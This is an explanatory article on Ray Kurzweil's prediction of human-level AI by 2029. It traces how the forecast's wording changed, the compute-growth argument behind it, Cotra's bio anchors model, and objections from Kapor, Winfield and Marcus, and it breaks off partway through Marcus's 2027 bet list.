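# The prediction that machines would surpass humans by 2029, and how such forecasts have aged

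## What Ray Kurzweil predicted for 2029

The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* recounts that he invented the first optical scanner that could read any typeface, then built a reading machine for the blind. He joined Google at the end of 2012 to work on language understanding. His forecast rests mainly on the growth of computing power, which he expects to remain exponential. It reached a mass readership in 2014, when a newspaper ran a headline saying that robots would be "smarter than us all" by 2029.

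Kurzweil's original measure was the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges chat by text with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which one it is. Turing did not specify how to run the test, so a short chat with a naive judge and a long interrogation by an expert can both be called a Turing test. Kurzweil has also used other measures for 2029 over time, so a history of the forecast has to track what he predicted as well as the date.

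### From a fifty-year window to a single year

The earliest version comes from Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). In that book, *Passing the Turing Test* argued that no single day would mark when computers passed the test, and it divided the process into four levels. At level 1, programs match people in narrow fields such as chess or medical diagnosis. At level 2, computers perform at or above human level in a wide variety of such tasks, and people rely on them. At level 3, a single system arguably passes the full test, but people dispute the method. At level 4, no reasonable person who knows the field still doubts that computers can pass.

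Kurzweil placed the world of 1990 at level 1. He expected level 2 around the end of the century and the first reports of level 3 in the decade after that, followed by several decades of argument. He drafted one such newspaper report, in which a laboratory announces a pass and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time. He expected level 4 "sometime between 2020 and 2070". Turing had expected success by 2000, and Kurzweil calculated that if his own range was right, Turing's estimate was off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. He added that his own prediction might be no more accurate.

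Some retellings have shrunk that window to one year. History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a 2014 encyclopedia passage according to which Kurzweil predicted "around 2020" in 1990 and revised the date to 2029 by 2005. In the 1990 text, however, 2020 is only the earliest year of the window. The error may come from a mix-up with another forecast. In *The virtual book revisited*, a February 1993 column for *Library Journal*, Kurzweil recalled predicting that machines would match the processing power of the human brain by 2019, and remarked that he should have said 2020 so as not to sound so precise. That forecast concerned hardware, and a computer with the brain's processing power would still need software that can hold a conversation.

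In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that computers would match the brain's memory and speed by around 2020 and seem to pass the Turing test about a decade later. At the end of the chapter on 2019, he interviews an invented woman of the future who has just judged a Turing test. The computer lost, but she needed about twenty minutes to spot it, and a few less sophisticated judges had no idea. In the chapter on 2029, written as if that year had come, computers appear to be passing forms of the test that human and nonhuman authorities consider valid, "although controversy on this point persists".

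In 1990 Kurzweil gave a range of years, and in 1999 he settled on 2029, which lies within it. He did not push the date back from 2020. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he called the prediction "consistent since my 1999 book", and the published record supports him on the year. But the 1999 forecast was easier to meet in one respect, because it allowed for a pass that people still dispute. Such a pass falls short of level 4 on his 1990 scale, and the original range was for reaching level 4.

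The Turing test takes up only a few lines of Kurzweil's chapter on 2029, which predicts far more. In that year, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of a thousand human brains. Machines have read everything that people have written and create significant new knowledge with little or no human help. Almost nobody works in production, agriculture or transportation. Many of the leading artists are machines, and most people accept machines' claims to be conscious. Kurzweil also wrote that it would be difficult to name a human capability that machines lacked. The forecast he usually restates is much narrower than the one in the chapter.

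Kurzweil bet on the narrower prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor took the other side of the $20,000 wager. Kurzweil describes its rules as much more difficult than other interpretations of the test. The winnings will go to either the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the Kurzweil Foundation. Kurzweil repeated the 2029 date for the Turing test in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but the book's main date was around 2045, when, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argued that a technological singularity would occur.

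### How computers became robots in 2014

The popular version of the forecast comes from The Observer's interview *Are the robots about to rise?* (22 February 2014). Its direct quotations from Kurzweil on the subject concern the Turing test. He recalled a show of hands at a Stanford conference after his 1999 book came out, when the AI experts present thought a pass was hundreds of years away and a good many thought it would never happen. By 2014, he said, his view was close to the median of expert opinion. The article's bolder claims, including that by 2029 computers would do everything humans do, "only better", are the interviewer's paraphrase.

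The article brought up robots when discussing Google's recent purchases of Boston Dynamics, which makes walking military machines, and several other robotics firms. Kurzweil's own project at Google was to get computers to read and understand text.

The Independent then covered the Observer interview in *Robots will be smarter than us all by 2029*, illustrated with a photograph of Boston Dynamics' BigDog robots. The headline changed "computers" to "robots", though the subheading and opening sentence kept "computers". It also changed "human level" to "smarter than us all", and the opening sentence described machines outsmarting "even the most intelligent humans". Later, the same story describes the Turing test as requiring intelligent behaviour equal to a human's. The headline also presented the prediction as a warning from Kurzweil, whereas the Observer's interviewer had portrayed him as a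 techno-optimist who expected the machines to make people smarter and fitter.

Kurzweil's views partly support the headline. He argued in the 2024 book that a program would have to hide its abilities to pass the test, because one that solved any mathematics problem instantly would be recognizable as a machine. By that reasoning, an AI able to pass would already far exceed the best humans in most fields, so "smarter than us" is a fair summary for those fields. The headline writer extended the claim to every field, and from text on a screen to robots.

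### The restatements of 2024 and 2026

By the time of the 2024 book, the usual name for the goal had changed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task an educated person can. Kurzweil adopted the term and applied it to his earlier predictions. He told the radio program Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted both the Turing test and AGI by 2029, defining AGI more loosely as a computer that can do anything a human can. The 1999 book's list of predictions for 2029 does not use the term, but it includes a remark that it is difficult to name a human capability that machines lack. That is close to the idea of AGI, so his claim is a reasonable reading of the old text.

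Kurzweil gave his clearest definition of AGI in June 2024, while correcting a misunderstanding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims that AGI is near, had taken a remark by Kurzweil to the journalist Steven Levy to mean that he had moved his prediction to a later year, perhaps 2032. In an email on 22 June, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil wrote that he had neither revised nor redefined the prediction. He still defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can", and still expected it by 2029. His remark to Levy had been about poetry. He said that matching the best human poets was "a higher bar" than a "mere" AGI would reach, and might take longer. Marcus corrected his essay but kept his own prediction that AGI will not arrive by 2029.

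The email settled the year but also narrowed the prediction. In 1999 Kurzweil had predicted that by 2029 machines would be working independently in the arts, including literature, and that many of the leading artists would be machines. A quarter of a century later, the best poets were a possible exception.

Early in 2026, Kurzweil restated the date on *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029," he said, as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. Responding to Elon Musk's prediction of 2026, he said that year would bring many things that resemble AGI but don't convince people, that 2027 or 2028 might convince them, and that by 2029 "everyone will accept it". According to TeamDay, his definition now requires expertise across thousands of fields, which no educated person has. General acceptance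 is also closer to level 4 of the 1990 scale than to the disputed pass in the 1999 chapter. The predicted year has not changed in 27 years, but the standard has been lowered and then raised, so anyone judging the forecast at the end of 2029 will have to choose which version to use.

### Why 2029 is not the singularity

In his most recent published remarks, Kurzweil gave no date for his predictions. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) asked whether people should merge their brains with AI, and he answered that putting language and purpose into a machine is a way of "expanding who we are". That merger is the core of what he calls the singularity, which he has long predicted for 2045, sixteen years after his 2029 date for human-level AI.

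Kurzweil distinguishes human-level AI, which he predicts for 2029, from the singularity, which he predicts for 2045. The Observer's introduction to its 2014 interview with him described the singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence overtakes human thinking, which is roughly what he expects for 2029. In his account, human-level AI helps engineers build connections between brains and computers. During the 2030s, these link the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of a person's mind then has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 it has millions of times the capacity. Kurzweil borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics as a metaphor for a change so large that people cannot grasp it with their present intelligence. He does not expect any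 rate of change to become infinite.

When Kurzweil was asked about 2045 in *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he brought up 2029 and the Turing test as a key point on the way there. The singularity, on his account, requires human-level AI, but AI could reach human level on schedule without the singularity following, for instance if surgeons never find a safe way to connect a healthy brain to a computer. The 2045 date may also be less firm than the 2029 one. On *Moonshots*, he said the next ten years would bring the singularity, which he defined as people becoming at least a thousand times more intelligent. His 2024 book gives a longer period and a larger multiple.

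### Four targets under one date

Setting the singularity aside still leaves four different achievements that people have in mind when they talk about 2029.

Kurzweil's oldest target for 2029 is a strict Turing test, the subject of his 2002 bet. A machine would pass if skeptical judges who knew the weaknesses of such systems questioned it for hours on any subject they liked and still could not tell it apart from the human participants.

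AGI, in the sense Kurzweil used in his email to Marcus, is about doing work rather than passing for human. A system would qualify if it could do a wide range of desk jobs without knowing in advance which ones, such as a month each as an accountant, a history teacher and a town planner, and supervisors found it as capable in each as an educated person who had learned the job. A top mark in an accountancy exam would not be enough. Kurzweil treats AGI and passing the Turing test as nearly the same achievement, but a system might do all the desk work in an office and still write in a way that no judge would take for human.

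The higher bar in the same email is AI that exceeds the best humans. In poetry, this would mean that critics regularly preferred a machine's poems to those of the finest living poets without knowing who wrote them. Machines can reach this level in one field long before another. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, when no computer could hold an ordinary conversation. Anyone claiming that AI has surpassed the best people therefore needs to say in which fields.

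The 2014 headline implies that robots would do every task better than people, including physical ones. A robot would have to enter an unfamiliar house, trace a leak behind a wall and repair it faster and more neatly than a good plumber. Other machines would have to outperform good workers in nursing, roofing and every other manual job. Kurzweil's 1999 prediction includes much of this, with almost no human workers in farming, factories and transport. His 2024 definition refers to any "cognitive task", which leaves out physical work.

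Two terms used in expert surveys come closest to the robot target. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor means the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both require much more than AGI does. Kurzweil did not address this difference in his 2024 book. To show how optimistic his date for the Turing test had once looked, he compared it with a 2018 survey in which AI experts predicted human-level machine intelligence around 2060. Part of the roughly thirty-year gap reflects disagreement about the speed of progress, and the rest arises because the experts were forecasting a harder milestone.

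## The case for 2029: the growth of computing power

Kurzweil arrived at 2029 by extrapolating the price-performance of computing, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. It has grown exponentially for about a century, and he expects the growth to continue. He used this trend and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does to predict when an ordinary computer would match a brain's computing power. He then allowed engineers about ten more years to produce the software, which he thought they would learn to do mainly by studying the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec made similar hardware forecasts.

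In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the brain's computing power by 2019, and that ten years later, by 2029, scientists would understand the brain well enough to recreate its methods. He called the hardware prediction "pretty non-controversial" and thought the software was the more interesting question. He was too optimistic about the hardware, and the software has come mostly from a method he treated as secondary.

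### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) compares 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second each delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic graph, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upward. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time Kurzweil wrote.

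People often credit this growth to Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil's graph starts decades before the chip and covers five technologies in turn, from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near its physical limits, following an S-shaped curve. On his account, overall growth continues because a new technology takes over as the old one stalls. He called this the law of accelerating returns and applied it to all information technologies, including DNA sequencing and communications.

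Kurzweil attributed this growth to feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design better ones. He gave the equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the computing speed that a unit of money buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t). He then added exponential growth in spending on computation. This makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, which matches the upward curve on his graph.

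The result depends on the assumption of strict proportion. More generally, knowledge could grow at a rate equal to some power of itself, dW/dt = Wᵃ. If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If a is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, a case Kurzweil worked through and found hard to believe because matter and energy are finite. If a is less than 1, because each discovery makes the next one harder, growth eventually falls behind any exponential. The appendix omits this last case. The equations therefore restate the exponential trend more than they explain it, and the forecast has to rest on measurements.

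A common objection to such forecasts is that exponential growth runs out of resources. Kurzweil gave the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run short of food and space. He replied that technology draws on resources that grow with it, because each generation of tools helps to build the next and human ingenuity responds to changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit, but calculated that computing would not come near it this century. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would then sustain the growth in computing power.

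Growth has continued, but through larger and more specialized silicon processors rather than nanotubes, above all the graphics chips (GPUs) that now run most AI. It has also been much slower than a doubling every year. The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, and about every two years for the chips AI researchers commonly used. Over those fifteen years, doubling every 2.46 years multiplies computing power per dollar by about 70, compared with more than 30,000 for doubling every year.

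The pace has picked up since. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. Almost all of the gain came after the middle of 2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Three years of uneven data are not enough to show whether the doubling time is shrinking steadily, as Kurzweil's formula requires. He correctly predicted that growth would continue past the point where others expected it to end, but he was wrong about its speed.

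### What a brain's worth of computing costs

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 million billion, calculations a second. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with an average of about 1,000 connections to others. He assumed that most of the computing happens in the connections, at about 200 calculations a second in each. Multiplying these three figures gives his estimate.

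To estimate when computers would match the brain, Kurzweil fitted a formula to his twentieth-century data and extended it. By that formula, computing power per dollar doubles about 22 times between 2000 and 2023, when $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain. Elsewhere in the same essay he expected personal computers to reach that level "by around 2020". In 2005 he halved his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁶, enough to simulate what each region does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. He did not think such differences mattered much, because at one doubling a year even a tenfold error shifts the date by little more than three years.

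Later work has left the range wide. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares four ways of making the estimate. One estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

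The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, the date is uncertain by about 13 years. At the recent rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, it is uncertain by about 23 years, and at the 2006–2021 rate, by about 33. An error that Kurzweil could dismiss is therefore larger than the gap between most of the forecasts that people argue about.

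Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² "bit-operations" a second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations a second. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy the different brain estimates on these dates:

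| Estimate of what the brain requires | Operations a second | Year in which $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of the plausible range | 10¹³ | about 2020 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | about 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2039 |
| Carlsmith, high end of the plausible range | 10¹⁷ | about 2043 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, every neuron in detail | 10¹⁹ | about 2055 |

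The dates are rough. They may be too early, because chips rarely reach their peak speed in practice and Epoch AI's prices exclude the server around the chip. But much AI software runs on 8-bit numbers, which would bring each later date forward by 1.7 years.

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by around 2020, which was about two decades too early by his own estimate of the brain's capacity. According to Carlsmith, a data-center chip that performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second cost roughly $10,000 in 2020. So $1,000 bought about 10¹³ operations a second, one two-thousandth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil thought a brain needed. At the end of 2025, it still bought less than one two-hundredth. His date was right only if a brain needs no more than the lowest estimate in Carlsmith's range.

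Slower progress on price hurts the 2029 forecast only to the extent that the $1,000 limit matters. Kurzweil chose $1,000 as the price of a personal computer, but a government or a large company can spend far more. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, twenty times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. It did not think like a person, because nobody had the software. Slower progress on price may therefore not delay the first human-level AI, although it does delay cheap versions.

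### The step from one brain to the singularity

Kurzweil used the same hardware figures to date the singularity to 2045, but the reasoning there is weaker. In 2005 he expected that by the early 2030s the world would spend at least $1 trillion a year on computation and that each $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so a year's spending would buy at least 10²⁶ calculations a second. At 10¹⁶ per brain, that equals the capacity of ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race. By the mid-2040s, when he placed the singularity, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and a year's output of computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

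AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed this argument from the book and found several gaps. Kurzweil compared one year's production of computers with all living human brains, when he should have counted every computer in use. This mistake moves the date by only a year, because if output doubles each year and machines last several years, the total stock is about twice the latest year's output. His threshold is harder to justify. He held that adding computing power equal to all of humanity's every year in the early 2030s would not yet change the world profoundly enough to count, but that adding a billion times as much would. He gave no good reason for drawing the line there, and AI Impacts thought the billionfold figure might serve at most as an upper limit.

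Kurzweil's 2029 date depended only loosely on hardware. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of about a thousand human brains by 2030, or 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. His 2005 book put the figure at 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s, which is 200 times less, but he kept the 2029 date because it now depended on software.

### Software without a map of the brain

In 2001 Kurzweil called fast hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and described more than one way to get the software. He found copying the brain the most compelling. Researchers would cut a frozen brain into thin layers and scan each one. Later, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record it from inside, a technology he expected to be viable by 2030. In the 2005 book he supported the timetable by pointing out that the resolution of brain scanners and the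 size of brain databases were both doubling every year. In the Computer History Museum interview he added that scientists had already modeled about twenty regions of the brain and would model the rest within twenty years.

That is a reason to expect fast progress, but it does not establish a date. AI Impacts pointed out that Kurzweil never measured the growth of brain science in years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so he had no calculation to show that the software would be ready on time. Brain scans can double in resolution every year without anyone learning how the brain produces speech.

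AI companies built their leading systems without scanning brains. These systems are networks of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, that start out with random settings. Engineers train a network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its settings after each error, and then train it further on tasks such as following instructions and solving problems. Kurzweil described something similar in 2001, when he wrote that developers could train massively parallel neural nets, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected computers to be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and wrote that they could then read all of the world's literature. But he gave this idea only one paragraph, compared with several pages for the brain-scanning plan.

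Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but an AI system must first be trained, which takes far more. Carlsmith gave the example of an image-recognition network that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to classify one picture. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. This fills a gap in Kurzweil's argument, because if companies can use computing power to make software, then a forecast of computing power is to some extent a forecast of software too. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes growth in computation as the key to AI progress, and better methods and data as also crucial.

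The companies got most of that computation by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. Chips that improve by 50% a year add much less. Kurzweil's equations include a term for growing expenditure, but he used it to explain why computers get cheaper, and his dates for matching the brain assume a fixed budget of $1,000.

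The other surprise was how quickly AI became cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and game playing. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, halving about every three months, which is about six times as fast as the cost of computing itself falls. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

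Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than fivefold two years later. One explanation from Roodman and Bye is that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the decline at five to ten times a year. Even the lower estimate is far more than cheaper chips can explain, so most of the drop must come from better models, more efficient ways of running them, and competition. This makes human-level AI on a home computer somewhat more plausible. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less, although the card has only a small fraction of the computing power that Kurzweil thought a brain needed.

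None of this is enough by itself to predict when AI will reach human level. A price curve for a test score begins only when some model achieves that score, so it cannot show when a model will first do something that no model has done.

Kurzweil's date depended on his expectation that brain science would deliver the software within a decade or so of the hardware. Large-scale training has been producing the software instead, and a defender of the forecast could say that the method doesn't matter as long as the software arrives on time. But nothing else in the original argument points to 2029 in particular, and the hardware also arrived later than he predicted. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, it will be partly because two of his errors offset each other. Computing got cheaper more slowly than he expected, but budgets grew and training methods improved much faster.

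His more general claim, that growth in computing power sets the pace of AI, has held up better, and people who do not share his views on the brain now plan around a similar idea. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They found it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030, and assumed that capabilities will rise without large jumps as computing power and research effort grow.

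### The same reasoning with a median of 2050

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a far more careful forecast of this type, using Carlsmith's work on the brain as one input. She asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI". Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* defines this as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", a higher bar than passing a Turing test.

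Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how Cotra's model worked. She did not know how much computation the training would take, so she chose several biological comparisons, or "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI had to learn. The most extreme counted the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over the whole of evolution. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. Then she projected three trends: how much companies would spend on training, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how much less computation better algorithms would need for the same result. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when the computation a company can buy reaches the amount required.

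Cotra assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 2.5 years, close to the 2.46 years Epoch AI later measured. Yet her forecast was some twenty years later than Kurzweil's. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she recalled in 2022 that the model had given a median of about 2050 and a roughly 15% chance by 2036. The model can give very different dates under different reasonable assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists medians of 2040 under her aggressive assumptions and 2090 under her conservative ones.

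By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and more than doubled the probability she gave to its arrival by 2036, to 35% (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Later evidence suggests she should have moved further. Astral Codex Ten traced most of the error to progress in algorithms, the trend she had studied least. Cotra had relied mainly on a paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold by 2019. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear tests. Her model had algorithms becoming about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's later data for the most advanced systems showed their efficiency roughly tripling each year.

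With all the trends combined, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. The training runs of 2020 fell around twelve orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. The choice of anchor mattered little by comparison. The extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, and a model that kept only the anchor based on a human brain learning tasks of hours to days gave almost the same dates.

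Other forecasters reached earlier dates by changing the same inputs. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adapted Cotra's model to its writer's assumptions, and by December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier. In 2025 the analyst John Crox updated a successor to Cotra's model with newer figures from Epoch AI, which moved its forecast from 2043 to 2030. That is within a year of Kurzweil's date but only weakly supports his argument. Crox's result depends on measurements of spending and algorithms from the 2020s, while Kurzweil chose 2029 two decades earlier, when he expected computing power per dollar to double about twice as fast as it has.

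## The case that 2029 is too early

Forecasts based on computing power assume that enough computation, spent on good training, will produce human-level ability. Sceptics doubt this, or doubt that "human-level" describes a single ability that machines could reach in a particular year. Expert surveys have also mostly put human-level machines well after 2029, but survey answers don't include arguments. The sceptics gave reasons, and some predicted specific things that machines would fail to do.

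### Learning about life from books

Mitchell Kapor set out his objection in the essay he wrote for his 2002 bet with Kurzweil. He argued that people's bodies and surroundings shape how they think, that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning, and that people learn mainly from experience, with book learning added on top. In his view, people have never put much of what they know about pain, taste or embarrassment into words, and perhaps could not. Kurzweil expected machines to get their knowledge by reading. Kapor thought a machine could read a whole library and still miss this tacit knowledge, and that a clever judge trying to expose the machine would find the gaps.

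Kurzweil answered that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and that engineers could learn how emotion works by studying the brain. There is now a better reply to Kapor, who needed to show both that a machine without a human life would lack some human knowledge and that a Turing test judge, who sees only the words, would notice. A system that has learned from millions of people's accounts of their feelings can describe a first heartbreak without having had one, just as someone blind from birth can explain that red suggests danger and that a ripe tomato is red, because other people talk about colours.

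Events since 2022 have gone against Kapor's prediction of what reading would produce, the part of his argument that people can already check. Systems that learned mostly from text now talk fluently about grief, cooking and jealousy, and ordinary judges in short Turing tests have often taken them for people. In Kapor's favour, AI companies now also train their systems on images and sound, and use people's ratings of the answers to shape how the systems talk.

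Kapor's prediction about the strict test is still open. A judge with hours to question a machine could ask about experiences that few people have ever described, such as pulling on a wet glove in the dark, and press for details. Kapor's deeper claim, that a machine without a body or feelings cannot have human experiences, might be true even if a machine passed the test and proved him wrong about what judges can detect.

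### Winfield's answer to the 2014 headlines

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, responded to the 2014 newspaper stories within two weeks. In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), he called Kurzweil "profoundly wrong" and asked what being as smart as a human could mean. He wrote that there are several kinds of intelligence, not one thing that people or animals have more or less of. IQ tests measure the logical kind, but emotional intelligence also matters for making decisions, and social intelligence lets people guess what others believe.

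Winfield also thought that nobody knew how to build such a machine. Its body and mind would have to be designed together, and engineers had no method for doing that. More computing power would not provide one, just as a heap of marble does not provide the design of a cathedral or the skill to build it. He expected that researchers would need whole new theories of intelligence, embodiment and development. Even a robot with the right potential would then have to grow up, as a child does, and might not reach an adult's level by 2029. He knew of no very large project working on all these problems together. One candidate, Robot Companions, was shortlisted for ten years of European Union funding but did not get it.

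His point about the kinds of intelligence has aged best. AI systems now far outperform most people at some mental tasks but make mistakes at others that few people would make. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of past forecasts, judged Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 "mostly false", but added that such uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites many scholars who contest the concepts of "intelligence" and "generality" themselves.

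A defender of the 2029 date can accept all this, because Kurzweil's 2024 definition of AGI, the ability to do any cognitive task that an educated human can do, doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Judges could assess each task separately, including those that call for empathy or tact. Winfield's objection applies more strongly to the headline, where "smarter" implies a single quantity.

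Events have contradicted his view that a theory of intelligence had to come first. Companies built systems with a wide range of abilities without one, and they still cannot fully explain how those systems work. His comparison with marble was half right, because fast hardware did not think without suitable software. But the software's design turned out to be fairly general, and the systems gained most of their know-how by training on what people had written.

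The argument about growing up has also weakened, at least for software. A company can train a model once and copy it, while every child has to learn to read separately. Models don't have to learn skills in the order children do, so one may handle university physics before any robot can reliably dress a toddler.

Winfield's most testable point was that people can learn something, generalise it and apply it to completely different problems, which he wrote remained an elusive goal for robotics and AI. One current test of that ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. In September 2026 the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. Its overall score was 63%, or 99% with different software connecting the model to the games. This is strong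 evidence that machines can transfer learning to new problems, although puzzles on a screen are a narrow sample of what people learn.

Winfield's conclusion was about robots, and it has held up much better. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2026 that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. The deadline for Winfield's prediction is still more than two years away, but the evidence so far favors him on his own terms, which consider body and mind together.

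### Marcus and his lists of tasks

Gary Marcus made his case easier to check by writing down what machines would not be able to do. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000 against it. Others raised the stake to $500,000, but a week later Musk had not answered.

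Marcus's main argument concerned rare events. The neural networks behind current AI learn from examples, and unusual situations supply few of them, so a system can look competent for a long time and then fail badly when something unexpected happens. People cope better because they can reason from incomplete information. His example was a Tesla that drove into a $3 million jet on a mostly empty airfield. He added that engineers had no good method for building complex thinking systems. When a network goes wrong, they can collect more data or make it bigger, but they cannot trace the fault as they would in an ordinary program, and fixing one problem often creates another.

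Marcus then named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs, as mathematicians write them, into a form that software can check.

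He would lose if AI managed at least three. In June 2024 he clarified that a single system would have to do all three, because three separate programs would not be general.

A second list came in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus bet against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He accepted odds of ten to one, so he will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. The new list keeps the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. It drops the kitchen because the two men wanted to leave out physical work. The additions include legal briefs with no invented cases, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

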